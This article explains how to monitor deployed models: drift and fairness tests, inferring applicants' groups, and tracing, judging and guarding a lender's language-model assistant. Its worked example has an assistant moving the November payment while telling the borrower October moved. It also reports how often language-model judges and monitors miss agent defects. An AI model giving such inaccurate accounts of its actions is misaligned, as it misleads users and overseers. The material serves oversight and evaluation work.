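| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats every customer with zero activity as a real inactive customer, who is likely to leave. Optimal transport matches current records with old ones and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same. That assumption suits a recording fault but not a change in behaviour. When both the recording and the behaviour changed, assuming no change would have given a better estimate than either method. More unlabelled data would not solve this problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different kinds of change and different error rates, so a method that is right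 for one kind will be wrong for another.

The lender's month-seven fault is a recording fault. Suppose an applicant in group B has a 70% chance of repaying, but the supplier's new code makes part-time income look lower, so the model estimates 40% and the lender refuses the loan. CBPE would count the refusal as 60% likely to be right, when the true figure is 30%. Leest and colleagues propose a better test, which is to reproduce the fault on old records with known outcomes, though engineers must first identify the fault. The lender could apply the supplier's new code to its launch data, rerun the model and count the extra mistakes. In experiments with simulated faults, representing both kinds of change generally improved the estimates.

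Solozobov used about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift to test a combination of indicators that needed no outcomes. The combination caught every change that affected the inputs but missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same. Fraudsters have a reason to produce this kind of drift, since they try to make their transactions look legitimate.

These studies all used historical data or simulations, which is typical of research on monitoring. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report tests in live use. The lender would be wise to investigate if the estimate falls, but a steady estimate does not prove that the model still works.

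Accuracy scores can mislead even after the outcomes arrive. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict which US mortgage borrowers will repay early, usually because they refinance. Xu tracked the monthly AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen loan that was repaid early had a higher score than a randomly chosen loan that was not. Xu also simulated each month with the same loans and the same number of early repayments, but kept the relation between scores and early repayment constant. For a model that Xu retrained every January, the simulations reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUC from 2004 to 2015 and 70% from 2016 to 2025. The margins of error are wide (57% to 100% and 48% to 100%), but a manager who concluded from a one-month dip in AUC that the model had deteriorated would often have been wrong.

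### How much data a fairness measurement needs

The selection-rate ratio can be calculated without repayment records, but it needs enough applicants to be precise. The next table shows the 95% confidence interval around the month-seven ratio of 0.75 for this lender, which has 1,000 applicants a month, and for a lender ten times as large. A week is counted as a quarter of a month.

| Applicants a month | After one week | After one month |
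|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.54 to 1.04 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

At the larger lender, one week of data is consistent with a ratio of 0.8, but one month rules it out. At the smaller lender, one week of data doesn't rule out even equal approval rates, and ruling out 0.8 would take more than six months. Most of the uncertainty comes from group B, which has only 200 applicants a month. Splitting group B further, for instance by sex, would give each part a wider interval.

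The lender's quarterly monitor uses a lower standard of proof, raising an alert when the measured ratio is below 0.80 even if the interval extends above 0.80. This is reasonable for starting an investigation, because an analyst who finds the faulty income code does not need to prove anything about the ratio. Stronger evidence matters more when an expensive decision is based only on the ratio.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

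Repeated fairness tests cause false alarms in the same way as repeated drift tests. If the lender tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, a fair model has a 46% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data collected so far each month also raises the false-alarm rate, though by a different amount. The Bonferroni correction works when the number of tests is known in advance, but monitoring has no planned end. One alternative is to start at 2.5% and halve the significance level after each test. By the twelfth month the level would be 0.05 ÷ 4,096, or about one in 80,000, and only a very large gap would trigger an alarm.

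*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes between two guarantees. A monitor can be correct with high probability at any single step, or with high probability at all steps of its run together. The twelve monthly tests have only the first guarantee. Sequential tests provide the second, so a manager can check the results as often as they like and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, build such a test from an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model favours group A. In each round, the auditor draws one applicant from each group. Let a be 1 if the model approved the applicant from group A and 0 if it did not, and define b in the same way for group B. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

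1 + s × (a − b)

where s is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.3, the money grows by 30% if the model approved only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 30% if it approved only the applicant from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the two approval rates are equal, no way of choosing stakes can make the money grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The auditor can therefore declare the model unfair as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life.

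In month seven, the model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. In 33% of rounds it approves only the applicant from group A, and in 18% only the one from group B. At a stake of 0.3, the gambler's money would typically reach $20 after about 130 rounds, or about three weeks of applications from group B.

But this test checks whether the approval rates are exactly equal, and the lender accepted a nine-point gap at launch, so the test would eventually raise an alarm even if the model never changed. Chugg and colleagues therefore also provide a version with a tolerance. When group A's approval rate is 60%, a ratio of 0.8 corresponds to 48% for group B, a gap of 12 points. The true gap is now 15 points, which exceeds the tolerance by only three. Subtracting the tolerance from each round's result makes the gambler's money grow far more slowly. Even with the best possible stake, raising an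 alarm would take over 3,000 rounds, or about 16 months of applications from group B. The required number of rounds rises with the inverse square of the excess, so cutting the excess from 15 points to three makes the test about 25 times slower.

Sequential testing removes the penalty for frequent checks, but it is still limited to the evidence in the sample. In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared their sequential betting test with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. The ordinary tests were occasionally faster, but only at settings where they raised false alarms more than half the time. With the halving correction, they were usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also kept its guarantee when an unfair model replaced a fair one partway through, but it isn't guaranteed to detect a gap that opens and later closes.

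Xu applies the same mathematics to accuracy, with the same alarm level of 20, and monitors the number of early repayments separately from which borrowers repay early. Monitoring starts in 2016, and the monitor for the number of early repayments first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for the retrained model and for one left unchanged since 2015. The main test for a weaker relation between scores and early repayment never raised an alarm. A bank with such results might adjust the overall level of the models' predictions and keep their rankings of borrowers. A more sensitive rule detected a weaker relation in the unchanged model in April 2018, but it can raise false alarms as often as about once every 20 months on average.

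*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines the few outcomes that have arrived with predictions for the remaining records. In simulations of concept drift, the method detected the drift more often than comparable tests. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a test for outside auditors, who may have to pay for or justify each query to a model. The test examines one record at a time and aims to use as few as possible. It can also use the model's scores if the auditor can see them, but it then measures a proxy for the fairness of the model's decisions.

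### When the lender does not know applicants' groups

Many lenders lack the group data needed to measure fairness, sometimes because the law bars them from asking for it. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race, national origin, religion or sex, with some exceptions, including one for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. For most home loans, however, federal rules require lenders to request the information. A bank may therefore be able to monitor racial gaps in its mortgages but not in its car loans.

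The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex is not on its list of specially protected data, so a lender in the EU may find it easier to monitor by sex than by ethnicity. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards that included limiting access to the data and deleting them afterwards.

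Where the law permits it, the simplest approach is to ask people which group they belong to. Their answers are usually the best available evidence, but they are voluntary, and a person may answer differently on different forms. If half of each group answered, the lender's one-month interval would widen from 0.64–0.88 to about 0.60–0.94. Asking after the decision can also bias the ratio. If 60% of approved applicants answered but only 40% of refused ones, the apparent approval rates would be 69% for group A and 55% for group B, and the ratio would rise from 0.75 to almost 0.80. Asking before the decision avoids this bias, provided that the model and the loan officers have no access to the answers.

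Another approach infers each person's group from name and address. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and a member of group B is twice as likely as a member of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant belongs to group B are

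(0.6 ÷ 0.4) × 2 = 3

which is a probability of 75%. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used the method to look for discrimination in car loans, and Meta used it in the advertising system it built after a settlement over housing advertisements. It needs no new questions, but the people concerned may not know that a company is guessing their race. In the EU, such guesses can themselves count as specially protected data.

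Errors in guessing applicants' groups can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender's software correctly labels 160 of the 200 applicants in group B but also assigns 40 of group A's 800 applicants to group B. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the model appears to approve 48% of group B and 59% of group A. The measured ratio is 0.81, so the monitor raises no alert, although the true ratio is 0.75.

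Errors in the inferred group labels can also exaggerate the gap between groups. For example, the software may mainly recognise members of group B who live in poorer districts. If the model approves only 40% of everyone labelled as group B, but 65% of the 40 members of group B whom the software misses, the measured ratio is 0.65. Using the probabilities as weights, instead of assigning each person to one group, avoids some of these errors. The result is still wrong if the model treats the groups differently among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. A lender could check the size of the error on a sample of applicants who have stated their group, though these volunteers may not be typical.

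Secure computation is useful when another organisation already holds the group data. Suppose a research institute has applicants' races and a lender has its decisions. Each splits its records into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Software calculates with the pieces and releases only totals, such as 90 approvals among 200 applicants in group B, so neither organisation sees the other's records. But the organisations must match people across their files, and matches can fail more often for some groups, such as people who have recently moved.

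Small totals can also expose individuals. If the institute releases a new total after each decision, the lender can work out the latest applicant's race. A common safeguard is to add random noise to the totals. Noise with a standard deviation of five approvals would widen the lender's one-month interval from 0.64–0.88 to about 0.62–0.91. The same amount of noise has less effect on larger groups and longer windows. The method protects data already collected, so it doesn't help if nobody has asked applicants for their race.

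### Fairness drift in hospital models

Unlike the lender, hospitals often record outcomes for nearly everyone, along with patients' race and sex. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used such records from 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to measure fairness drift, a change over time in the gap between groups. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by patients' self-reported race and sex. Doctors did not use these models, so the predictions could not have affected the outcomes.

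The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. Race gaps in the readmission model stayed stable even as its overall performance declined. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew in all three models. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could not have seen which gaps had grown and which had stayed stable.

The researchers also kept a second set of models, which they updated whenever calibration in the whole population got worse. The death model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Updating the pneumonia model made it more accurate for both Black and white patients, but the new gap between them remained. Updates brought the gap in accuracy between men and women close to its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the death model and had no effect on it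 in the pneumonia model.

Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women shrank because its calibration got worse for men and stayed steady for women. Updating the model helped men more than women, and in later years the updated model had a larger calibration gap than the original. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so an update designed for the whole population would mainly reflect them. If the hospital had judged fairness only by the size of this gap, it would have preferred the original model, even though that model had become worse for men.

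Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many combinations of outcome, group and metric without fully correcting for multiple tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Even with 1.74 million operations, they had too few patients of other races to compare them quarter by quarter. The study is still strong evidence that a gap measured at launch may change, but it doesn't settle what a hospital should do when a gap grows. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* had already raised the question of whether and when such a change should lead a hospital to pause a clinical tool. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between men and women grew while the calibration gap shrank, so the answer would depend on which metric the hospital had chosen beforehand.

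## Monitoring language models and agents

The lender's loan model and the hospitals' surgical models make predictions that can later be checked against what happened. Suppose the lender also introduces an assistant, built on a language model, that answers borrowers' questions and can change payment dates in the lender's records. If a borrower asks why a payment went up, the assistant could give many different good or bad answers, and the lender couldn't use later repayment records to tell whether the answer it gave was good.

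Tests before launch are also less informative, because the same input can produce subtly or even vastly different outputs, as Rao and colleagues point out. An assistant that answers a certain question wrongly one time in 20 would still pass ten tests of that question in a row 60% of the time. Generative systems also give staff more to measure, including correctness, relevance, faithfulness to source documents, toxicity and compliance with policy, according to Naveed and colleagues. If the assistant looks up the lender's policies before it answers, staff have to grade the search and the answer separately to tell whether a bad answer came from a missing document or from a misreading of the right one.

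The lender probably rents its language model from a supplier, which can change the model, its safety filters or the software that runs it without telling the lender. Unlike the loan model's decisions, the assistant's answers can therefore drift even when the questions and the lender's own software stay the same. Customers experienced this during quality incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. One way to detect such drift is to send the assistant the same test questions every day and compare its grades over time.

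### Following one run

On 3 October a borrower asks the assistant to move this month's payment to the 20th. The assistant looks up the loan and changes the date of the November payment instead, but replies that the October payment is now due on the 20th. The borrower is satisfied and the software reports no error.

A trace is the recorded sequence of prompts, outputs and tool calls in one run of an AI assistant. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, arranges the trace as a tree of timed steps called spans. Its *Inside the LLM Call* describes a top span for the whole run, with a span below it for each call to the language model and each use of a tool.

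| Step | Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the lender opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `invoke_agent` | Agent's name, total time | Borrower's message and final reply |
| Model decides to look up the loan | `chat` | Model's name, amount of text in and out, time taken | Full prompt and output |
| Software looks up the loan | `execute_tool` | Tool's name, time taken, any error | Loan number and the record returned |
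| Software changes the date | `execute_tool` | Tool's name, time taken, any error | New date: 20 November |
| Model writes the reply | `chat` | Model's name, amount of text in and out, time taken | "Your October payment is now due on the 20th" |

The mistake appears only in the last column. OpenTelemetry does not record content by default because prompts and tool calls can contain sensitive data. With that setting, the lender would see a quick run with no errors, and nobody could grade the answer. If the lender turns on content capture, borrowers' financial details will be stored in another system, possibly at another company. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, recommends that teams first decide where they may capture content, what they will filter out, how long they will keep it and who may read it.

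Common names for these fields let a team send its traces to a different tool without rewriting all its software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's version, an identifier for the conversation, the name of the model that the application requested, such as "gpt-4", and the name of the model that replied, such as "gpt-4-0613". The lender could set an alert for any change in the name of the replying model, though this would miss changes that the supplier made to the model without renaming it.

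The conventions are still unfinished. According to Wang, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms the transfer. Field names may change again, so an upgrade could break a chart or an alert. The traces contain only the steps that engineers have set up their software to record. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that passes requests to language models, and Wang acknowledges that a gateway cannot record a tool call that bypasses it.

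### The tools and their owners

Arize Phoenix and Langfuse collect traces from applications and display them to the applications' operators. A developer can open the borrower's conversation, expand each step and see what the tool received. Phoenix can also run automatic evaluations and compare experiments, such as runs with two versions of the assistant's instructions. Arize AX, a related commercial product, adds continuous evaluation and monitoring of live systems. ClickHouse (2026) describes Langfuse as a platform for observability (following a system's behaviour from its recorded data), evaluation and prompt management.

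Both tools changed hands in 2026. Dynatrace bought Arize for $915 million, according to CRN's *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*. Dynatrace said in August that it intended to support Phoenix and to help maintain OpenInference, Arize's open specification for traces, which builds on OpenTelemetry. Phoenix is still in development, since Arize AI's *arize-phoenix 22.0.1* (2026) records a release on 21 November, seven weeks after news that the sale had closed. In *Langfuse joins ClickHouse*, Langfuse's founders, Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert (2026), promised in January to keep the product open source and to let customers run it on their own computers. Running it themselves matters to customers like the lender, which could then store borrowers' conversations without sending them to the vendor.

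### Choosing which runs to grade

A busy service produces more runs than anyone can read, and grading each one with a second language model costs money, so teams usually take a sample. Software can decide whether to keep a run's trace as soon as the run starts. OpenTelemetry names five fields that should be available at that moment, but the operation type, provider, requested model, server address and server port don't indicate whether the run will go wrong.

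Suppose a lender's assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month, of which 100 are harmful, perhaps because the assistant gives borrowers dangerous financial advice. A random sample of 2% contains 200 conversations and, on average, two harmful ones, but has a 13% chance of containing none. The lender could instead wait until each conversation ends and keep every one with an error, a complaint or an unusual number of steps. This would help staff find faults, but the sample would overstate the share of harmful conversations across the service. To estimate that share, the lender needs a random sample as well, or it can weight each sampled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

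After a run is selected, a person, a piece of code or a language model grades it. OpenTelemetry has a standard way to attach the score, label and explanation to the trace, but does no grading itself. Staff can then filter for low-scoring conversations, read them and add the failures to the tests for the next version.

Ordinary code is the best evaluator when the rule is exact. For the borrower's request, a short program could compare the month in the tool call with the month in the reply. Code cannot easily detect whether an explanation of a late fee was misleading, so many teams use language models for such checks.

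### Language-model judges

A language-model judge is a language model used to grade another system's outputs. Its prompt typically contains the conversation, grading instructions and the required answer format. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google employees, recommends that the judge follow an explicit written policy or rubric and preferably come from a different model family than the system it grades, and that developers validate it against human judgement. A person can check a judge's answer to "Did the reply state the correct late fee?" more easily than its answer to "Was this a good reply?", because the second question leaves the judge to choose its own standard.

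Even a fairly accurate judge produces misleading totals when harm is rare. Suppose a judge grades all 10,000 of the assistant's conversations, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged conversations are harmful. If the lender used the flagged rate as its rate of harm, it would report 5.85%, almost six times the true rate of 1%. The rarer the harm, the more accurate the judge has to be on harmless cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a violation rate of 0.1%. A labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would overstate this rate by 90%, and about half of its flags would be false.

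A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true rate. Let h be the share of conversations that are harmful, r the share that the judge flags, s the share of harmful conversations it catches (its sensitivity), and c the share of harmless ones it correctly leaves alone (its specificity). The flagged conversations consist of correct flags and false ones:

r = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

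Solving for h, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in its own notation, gives

h = (r + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

With the lender's numbers, h = (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which 90 of the 585 flagged conversations are harmful, so people still have to read them.

The lender can get values for s and c only by having people label a set of conversations and comparing their labels with the judge's. Small errors in c change the estimated rate of harm considerably. If people label 500 harmless conversations and the judge is right about 95% of them, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 93.1% to 96.9%. Putting those values into the formula gives rates of harm from below zero to 3.2%. To know c to within half a percentage point, the lender would need about 7,300 labelled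 harmless conversations, which is most of a month's traffic.

Harmful examples are harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten, and a judge that caught nine of them might have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing labels between harmful and harmless conversations that narrows the final confidence interval. When harm is this rare, most of the labels should go to harmless conversations, because small errors in c have the largest effect.

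*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge also has to do better than random guessing. If a judge flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, s + c = 1 and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable as s + c approaches 1. If a judge caught only 20% of harmful conversations and left 95% of harmless ones unflagged, the divisor would be 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the estimate by almost seven points.

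Another method in the same study, which avoids the division, starts from the rate of harm that people found in the labelled sample. It then adjusts that rate according to whether the judge flags a larger share of conversations in the full set than in the sample. If the judge is inaccurate, the method can give the judge's flags little weight and rely mostly on the human labels.

The labelled conversations must also resemble those that the judge will grade. Reusing old values of s and c for a new assistant assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both assistants, but it may not if the new one writes longer or more confident replies. The judge may also run on a supplier's model that changes without notice. The lender would therefore be wise to have people label a few hundred fresh conversations each quarter, and again whenever either model's name changes.

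### How often judges agree with people

Recent studies of agents report that judges agree closely with humans when given specific criteria. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone according to the user's preferences, compared a judge with human labels on 100 runs. The judge matched the labels on 95.7% of individual criteria, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89, and on 97.0% of verdicts about whether the task succeeded. Only one person labelled each run, so the comparison does not show how often two people would agree.

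Two people labelled each of 400 items for *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages. Three judges reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.81 against the human labels, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.84. All three were slightly more lenient than the human labellers. Voting can remove errors that only one judge makes, but not a leniency that they all share. Their leniency did not change the ranking of the agents, but it would matter to a lender that wanted to know an agent's actual failure rate.

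The way researchers treat ambiguous cases can raise the reported agreement between a judge and people. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but when a person marked a case as ambiguous, the researchers counted it as agreement with the judge. A judge is most likely to differ from people on these cases, so the true agreement is probably lower.

Simple percentage agreement is also a poor guide to rare harms. In the lender's example, the judge agrees with the correct labels on 95% of conversations, but a useless judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99%. Kappa ranks the two better, giving about 0.25 for the working judge and 0 for the useless one. Agents often fail in benchmarks, so a judge that does well on benchmarks has mostly shown that it can recognise common failures.

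Judges may also grade consistently but disagree with an outside standard. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), judges' self-agreement was 98.2% on runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, but they agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. Some of this disagreement may come from faults in the benchmark's scoring rather than errors by the judges. The same study cites a review of 1,302 web-agent runs in which rule-based scoring reported fewer successes than people did. Still, the gap between the two tau2-bench figures shows that getting the same grade from a judge twice is no evidence that the grade is right.

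Judges may not be interchangeable either. The study also cites Chou (2026), which found only moderate consistency among the scores of code-quality judges (intraclass correlations of 0.457 to 0.565, where 1 would be perfect). The attitude the prompt asked the judges to take had a large effect. A team that switches to a cheaper judge or rewrites the rubric may therefore see its quality scores jump even though the assistant has not changed, and should regrade some old runs with the new judge before comparing scores across months.

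### Failures within long runs

The borrower's request involved one wrong argument in a run of a few steps, but an agent that uses a computer may take hundreds of steps. A later step may make sense only in light of an earlier one, so a judge has to follow the whole sequence, often through screenshots as well as text. Naveed and colleagues warn that checking only the final reply can miss loops, unnecessary tool calls, unfinished work and correct answers reached by unsafe actions. Even judges given the whole run found only 45% of the defects in runs whose final answer was correct, according to research by Mohammadi (2026) cited in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*.

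*BabelJudge* (2026) tests for such errors by damaging a correct run in one of nine ways, so the better version is known without human labels. It describes three weaknesses specific to judging agent runs. Judges may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps add nothing, overlook a call to a tool that does not exist, or overlook a wrong value passed to a real tool. The lender's wrong month is a mistake of the last kind.

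Results from live use are worse than most benchmark results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing. With a judge this weak, a rate of zero reveals almost nothing about how many defects exist. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate might be 29% to 56%. The researchers call this range an illustration because the formula needs the share of faulty turns that the judge catches, and they had measured the share of defect patterns.

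Researchers are starting to test the judges more systematically. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) provides 931 phone-agent runs, labelled by human experts, from six benchmarks and 59 apps. It finds that a judge that misclassifies even 10–15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents. A company that uses a judge's scores to choose between two versions of its assistant could therefore pick the worse one. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has the judge assess each step by identifying which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent made progress on it or completed it. A person can then use these grades to find a particular step to review, which saves more time than a single verdict on a run of several hundred steps.

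### Guardrails

A judge usually grades a conversation after it ends. A guardrail on the lender's assistant could check the borrower's message before it reaches the model, or the model's reply or tool call before it takes effect. The check may be a fixed rule, such as removing anything that looks like a card number, or a model that sorts text into categories. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model trained to do this kind of sorting. If the text fails the check, the guardrail can block it, remove part of it, substitute a standard reply or pass the conversation to a member of staff.

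Error rates matter more for a guardrail because nobody reviews its decisions before they take effect. If the lender used the judge from the earlier example as a guardrail, it would interrupt 495 harmless conversations a month and stop 90 harmful ones. If a stricter threshold reduced false flags from 5% to 0.5% but caught only 60% of harmful conversations, the guardrail would interrupt about 50 harmless conversations and stop 60 harmful ones. The lender could use the stricter threshold to block replies and the more sensitive one to choose conversations for people to read later.

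Guardrails on actions can be simpler than guardrails on text. The lender could require the assistant to display the exact old and new payment dates and wait for the borrower to confirm them before the software changes anything. The borrower could then notice the wrong month. Larger actions, such as writing off a fee, could require an employee's approval. In a survey of 919 leaders of agent projects, 45% said they lacked clear rules for when agents could act alone and when a human needed to intervene, according to Dynatrace. Dynatrace sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the result.

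A guardrail's record of blocked messages is useful monitoring data too. A sudden rise in blocks might mean that borrowers are asking about something new, that someone is misusing the assistant or that the supplier has changed the model. The number of blocks alone does not show which, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked conversations. They should also read a sample of the allowed ones to look for cases the guardrail missed.

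### Finding unexpected uses

Judges and guardrails check for problems that someone has already described. People also change how they use a product as they get used to it. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues give this as one reason why user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring health systems. A company could find new uses by reading conversations, but reading millions of them is impractical and would intrude on users' privacy.

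Anthropic described a different approach, Clio, in December 2024. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the language model gives each group a title and description. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users, and a language model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, and how common each is.

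Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. The company also applied it to a million real conversations. Clio helped to identify a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, which a judge that graded one conversation at a time would probably have missed because each conversation looked harmless.

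Anthropic acknowledges that Clio makes mistakes, including false positives, and says it does not use the results to take automatic action against users. It also recognises that others could use a similar system for inappropriate surveillance. Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions and on a minimum size for each group. These protections make exposure less likely but provide no mathematical guarantee against it. The minimum size also hides rare problems. If a fault in the lender's assistant affected only a dozen borrowers, as the income-coding fault may have done, their conversations might never form a group large enough for analysts to see. A group description such as "borrowers asking to move a payment" also does not show whether the assistant moved the right payment.

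### Fairness and documentation functions

Monitoring products for language models have few features for assessing fairness. A team can write a rubric for toxic or stereotyped replies, have a judge apply it and plot the scores over time. It can also send the assistant pairs of test messages that differ only in the borrower's name and compare the replies. The standard OpenTelemetry fields cover the model, the agent, the conversation and its cost, but not the user's sex, race or age. To compare groups of real borrowers, the lender would have to obtain and add that information itself, which is difficult both legally and in practice. It would also have to decide what counts as a favourable outcome, such as the assistant solving the borrower's problem.

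The judge can also create a false gap between languages. *BabelJudge* found that judges were notably less reliable in Swahili, largely because their choice between two answers depended on the order in which they saw them. Suppose the lender's assistant solves 80% of problems in both English and Swahili. Its judge recognises 90% of the successes in English and 75% in Swahili, and in both languages it mistakes 10% of failures for successes. The measured success rates would be 74% in English and 62% in Swahili, even though the assistant performs equally well in both. To correct for this, the lender would need a human-labelled sample for each language.

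The products offer more support for documentation, although they present it as engineering. Langfuse manages prompt versions, Arize's products keep test datasets and experiment results, and a trace can include the agent's description and version. Together these records give a fuller history of the system than most model cards do. But they do not cover what the assistant is for, who it might harm or who approved its release, so the lender would still need a model card and some form of approval.

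## From alert to action

At the end of month nine, the lender's quarterly monitor calculates a selection-rate ratio of 0.75 and emails the head of credit risk. The supplier began using its new code for part-time income three months earlier. The email gives the ratio, the threshold and the dates, but nothing about the supplier or part-time income.

### Following one alert to its cause

If the head of credit risk is on holiday and the deputy has changed jobs, the alert email could sit unread for weeks. A simple safeguard is to require a reply within one working day and to send the alert to a third person if nobody answers.

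The recipient then has to judge whether the fall is real. The monitor catches a fall to 0.75 about 91% of the time and raises a false alarm in about 8% of ordinary quarters. If a fault of this size were present in one quarter out of 20, the chance that an alert was real would be

(0.05 × 0.91) ÷ (0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.08) ≈ 0.37

This is too low to justify stopping the model immediately and too high to ignore, so the head of credit risk assigns an analyst.

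The analyst can rule out several causes from the lender's records. The share of group B applicants the model recommends for approval has fallen as much as the share finally approved, so the loan officers are not responsible. The model version and the cut-off score have not changed. That leaves the input data, so the analyst splits group B's applicants by characteristics such as branch, age and type of income. Suppose 40 of the group's 200 monthly applicants have part-time income, and the model approved half of such applicants at launch.

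| Group B applicants, months seven to nine | Number | Approvals expected at launch rates | Actual approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| With part-time income | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| All others | 480 | 246 | 246 |
| Total | 600 | 306 | 270 |

The shortfall of 36 approvals is about three times the typical chance variation for group B as a whole, and almost seven times for applicants with part-time income. An analyst who checks enough subgroups will find some gaps by chance, but almost never one this large. The supplier's files show a new code from the start of month seven, and a phone call confirms the change.

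The diagnosis determines which responses would work. Going back to the previous model would not help, because it would read the same wrong incomes. Retraining could make matters worse, because the new model could learn to treat the wrong incomes as normal. The proper repair is to translate the supplier's new code into the old one, and engineers might need a few days to write and test that translation.

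In the meantime the lender can stop the model or restrict it. If the lender stops it and an underwriter needs half an hour for each application, handling all 1,000 a month would take 500 hours, the work of three or four full-time staff. If 140 of the 1,000 applicants have part-time income, having underwriters handle only those applications would take 70 hours. The underwriters would have to ask for payslips, since they couldn't rely on the income field either.

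After the repair, the lender should check that it worked. With correct incomes, the model should approve about 20 of group B's 40 part-time applicants each month instead of eight, a difference that would be clear from one month of data. The repair doesn't help applicants the lender has already refused, but the lender can rerun their applications with the correct incomes and contact those who should have had a loan. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher price.

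### Which steps the tools automate

The lender's software calculated the ratio and sent the email, and people did everything else. Naveed and colleagues found much the same division of work across their sources.

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the signal | Sends alerts automatically and prepares parts of reports | Open and read dashboards |
| Judge whether it matters | Compares a measurement with a threshold | Decide whether the change is harmful and urgent |
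| Find the cause | Collects logs and traces; calculates which inputs influenced the outputs | Read the logs, compare subgroups and interpret the results |
| Respond | Blocks content with guardrails; retrains some models | Approve some retraining; handle faults that no automatic rule covers |

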